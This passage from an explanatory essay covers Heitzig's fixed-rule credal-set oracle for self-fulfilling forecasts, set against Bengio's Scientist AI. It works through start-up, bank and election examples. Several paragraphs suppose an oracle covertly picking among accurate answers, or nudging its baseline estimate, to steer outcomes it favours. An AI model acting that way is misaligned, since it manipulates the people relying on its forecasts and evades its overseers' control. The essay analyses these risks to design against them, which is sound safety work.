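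The designers accept part of this. The 2025 proposal warned that anyone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting the results back. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio described doing something similar on purpose. A program would query the Predictor for how likely each possible action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness, and the surrounding code compares these estimates with set limits before allowing the change. Bengio told Wiblin that the guarantee covers harm the AI causes of its own accord, not harm by people who misuse it.

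Another participant in the forum discussion gave the best reply to the objection. A powerful agent is worrying because its outputs are selected to cause a certain outcome, and if people try to prevent that outcome, the agent changes its outputs to cause it anyway. An honest oracle doesn't adapt this way. If asked how likely a patch is to work once installed, it gives the same probability whether or not the person asking will install it. People who follow its plans are still pursuing their own goals, and they can stop.

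That reply is convincing for most questions, but a footnote excludes self-fulfilling prophecies. In the bank example, an accurate answer has to account for how readers respond to it. When several answers would be accurate, the difference between an oracle and an agent is how the system chooses among them. An oracle that picks the answer whose consequences it favours is acting as an agent, however accurate it is.

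The same participant argued that systems are more likely to become dangerous agents the more their training depends on distant outcomes in the world. Training that rewards a system for a company's share price over several years depends heavily on such outcomes, while training that grades only the system's answers depends on them very little. A commenter replied that agency is useful, so a system trained without it may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that extra power may make agency more likely. Nobody in the discussion had measured the net effect.

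Another objection is that the data may fit several models of the world, each with its own consistent set of answers, and a superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing. An ideal system would have no choice to make, because the posterior averages over all the models, weighted by how well each explains the data. A real network only approximates that average, so the objection still applies to it.

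### Answering with a set

Public forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all be accurate for the founder's start-up, so an oracle that reports one of them is making a decision about her company on grounds that were not in her question. A capable system could learn to use any freedom in that decision to bring about outcomes it favoured. Heitzig therefore proposes that the scaffold choose between accurate answers by a fixed rule, which determines the set of probabilities, or credal set, that the oracle reports.

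To apply the rule, we need to define when a set remains correct after people read it. Let f(C) be the event's chance after the oracle announces the set C. For a set with one member, this is the ordinary reaction function. For the empty set, f(∅) is the baseline, the event's chance if the oracle declines to answer.

A simple requirement would be that f(C) lies in C. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always passes this test but gives the founder no information. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} also pass, but they share no members, so there is no single smallest passing set and somebody would again have to choose. The test also doesn't account for the founder narrowing the answer down, for example by treating "0.1 or 0.9" as 0.9.

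Heitzig's stronger requirement deals with all of these problems. A set is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

Whichever part of the answer readers adopt, the resulting chance is one of the numbers in the answer. Each of those numbers also results from readers adopting some part of the answer, so the oracle includes no possibilities that couldn't arise.

Let F(C) be the right-hand side, which collects the reactions to every subset of C. The strongly self-consistent sets are those with F(C) = C. Enlarging C gives it more subsets, so F(C) can gain members but never lose any, which is the condition for applying the Knaster–Tarski theorem. For single forecasts, that condition meant that a higher forecast could never lower the event's chance. Here we order sets by whether one contains the other, so the condition holds however erratically people react. The theorem then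 guarantees a smallest strongly self-consistent set, which lies inside all the others, and the oracle reports that set.

The reported set always includes the baseline, because the empty set is a subset of every set, so the answer is never empty. If the forecast has no influence, the answer is a single number, such as 0.7 for rain. The rule also treats an event and its opposite alike, so it would give equivalent answers about the start-up's success and its failure. The exponential scoring rule, by contrast, gave the forecaster a stake in one outcome.

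### Two answers for one start-up

Heitzig works through the start-up example with a made-up reaction function. If the oracle announces a single number p, the chance of success becomes

g(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, and 0.8 is unstable. With no answer, the chance is 0.4. When the oracle announces several numbers, the uncertainty unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back towards 0.4:

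f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

where w is the distance between the lowest and highest numbers in C, and m is the midpoint between them.

The oracle can build the smallest set from nothing by applying F again and again:

1. The empty set has only itself as a subset, and the reaction to it is 0.40. The first set is {0.40}.
2. Announcing 0.40 would lower the chance to 0.31, so the next set is {0.31, 0.40}.
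3. This set has four subsets. Announcing 0.31 alone leads to 0.23, and announcing both numbers leads to 0.27. The set becomes {0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40}.
4. Further rounds add more numbers, which fill in the range down to 0.10.

The final answer contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus separate points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It includes neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The process starts at 0.4, below the unstable forecast of 0.8, and drifts downwards without reaching the optimistic forecasts.

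Heitzig also offers an even-handed rule, under which the oracle reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set that includes the baseline and every accurate single forecast. For the start-up, that set is the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

Putting the two sets into Heitzig's formula shows what each would do to the company if people reacted to the answer as a whole:

| Oracle's answer | Chance of success afterwards |
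|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Smallest set | 0.22 |
| Even-handed set | 0.41 |

Asking an oracle that follows the smallest-set rule would nearly halve the founder's chances. Heitzig set out to remove the oracle's choice, not its influence, and the oracle still has a good deal of influence. The even-handed answer also leaves more for readers to decide. If the founder and her investors all settled on 0.9, the company would have a 90% chance of success. However, the definition covers only one reading at a time, and investors may not all settle on the same number.

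### From the baseline to an equilibrium

The scattered points in the smallest set are awkward to report. Heitzig therefore considers oracles that may announce only intervals, and proves that the answer then often takes a simple form. The theorem holds when the function g is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and when announcing an interval never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it.

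Let a be the baseline, and let p* be the limit of the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)) and so on. The smallest self-consistent interval then has endpoints a and p*.

The interval has to contain a. A reader might adopt a as the forecast, so the interval must also contain g(a), then g(g(a)), and so on to the limit. It doesn't have to extend any further, because the sequence can't pass a fixed point when g is increasing.

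For the bank, the baseline is 0.3 and the sequence falls towards 0.1, as the newspaper's daily corrections did. If depositors meet the condition about ranges, the oracle reports the range from 0.1 to 0.3. For the factory, the baseline is 0.5, and the oracle reports exactly 0.5 because that forecast comes true even though people react to it. The founder's reaction to uncertainty violates the condition about ranges. Without that reaction, the oracle would have given her the range from 0.1 to 0.4.

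Heitzig shows why extending the interval to the nearest stable forecast fails. If the start-up's baseline were 0.6, the nearest stable forecast would be 0.9, so the oracle would report 0.6 to 0.9. But a founder who adopted 0.6 would bring the chance down to about 0.54, which is outside the interval.

### What a fixed rule costs

The intervals can be wide even when only one public forecast is accurate and the oracle has nothing to choose between. In the earlier election example, that forecast is 78%, but the interval must include both the baseline of 90% and the 64% chance that follows a forecast of 90%. If voters meet the condition about ranges, the oracle reports "between 64% and 90%" instead of 78%.

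A small change in the baseline can also change the answer a lot. If uncertainty doesn't unsettle the founder, the oracle reports a chance between 0.10 and 0.79 when her baseline is 0.79, but between 0.81 and 0.90 when it is 0.81. Nobody could estimate a start-up's prospects to within two percentage points, yet a difference of that size decides whether her investors read a pessimistic answer or an optimistic one. A system that could shift its estimate of the baseline slightly could therefore still steer the outcome, even under a fixed rule.

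For this reason, Heitzig's rule needs a predictor with no incentive to influence the outcome, and Heitzig presents the rule as a complement to Scientist AI. A neural network would estimate f, and a separate search would find the set. Developers would use an ordinary proper scoring rule to grade the network on what happened after the report people actually saw. They would let no training signal pass back through the search.

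The network must still estimate reactions to reports that nobody has seen. If the oracle works in whole percentage points, it has 101 single forecasts to consider, 5,151 intervals and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sets. After each question, it gets data on only the report it gave. Restricting answers to intervals and rounding their ends outwards guarantees that the search finishes in a limited number of steps, but it doesn't show how readers would react to the other reports. Heitzig lists how to estimate f among the open questions.

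A range of probabilities may be more useful inside the system than in a newspaper. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of serious harm. It could allow an action with an estimated risk of 1% to 3%, block one at 8% to 12%, and ask a person to review one at 1% to 12%. Given only a single estimate of 4%, the guardrail would have allowed the last action, and no one would have learned how uncertain the estimate was.

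Somebody must also choose between the smallest-set rule and the even-handed one. Heitzig regards both as free of discretion, since people fix the rule in advance, leaving the system nothing to select. That makes abuse harder, because a rule that covers every question can't easily favour one company or candidate. But the two rules can have very different effects. Suppose the bank's depositors react to the midpoint of the published range. Publishing the smallest interval, 10% to 30%, would cut the chance of a run from 30% to about 16%, while publishing the even-handed interval, 10% to 90%, would raise it to about 48%. The bank does better under the smallest-set rule and the founder does better under the even-handed one. An operator who switched rules to suit each case would bring back the discretion that Heitzig wanted to remove.
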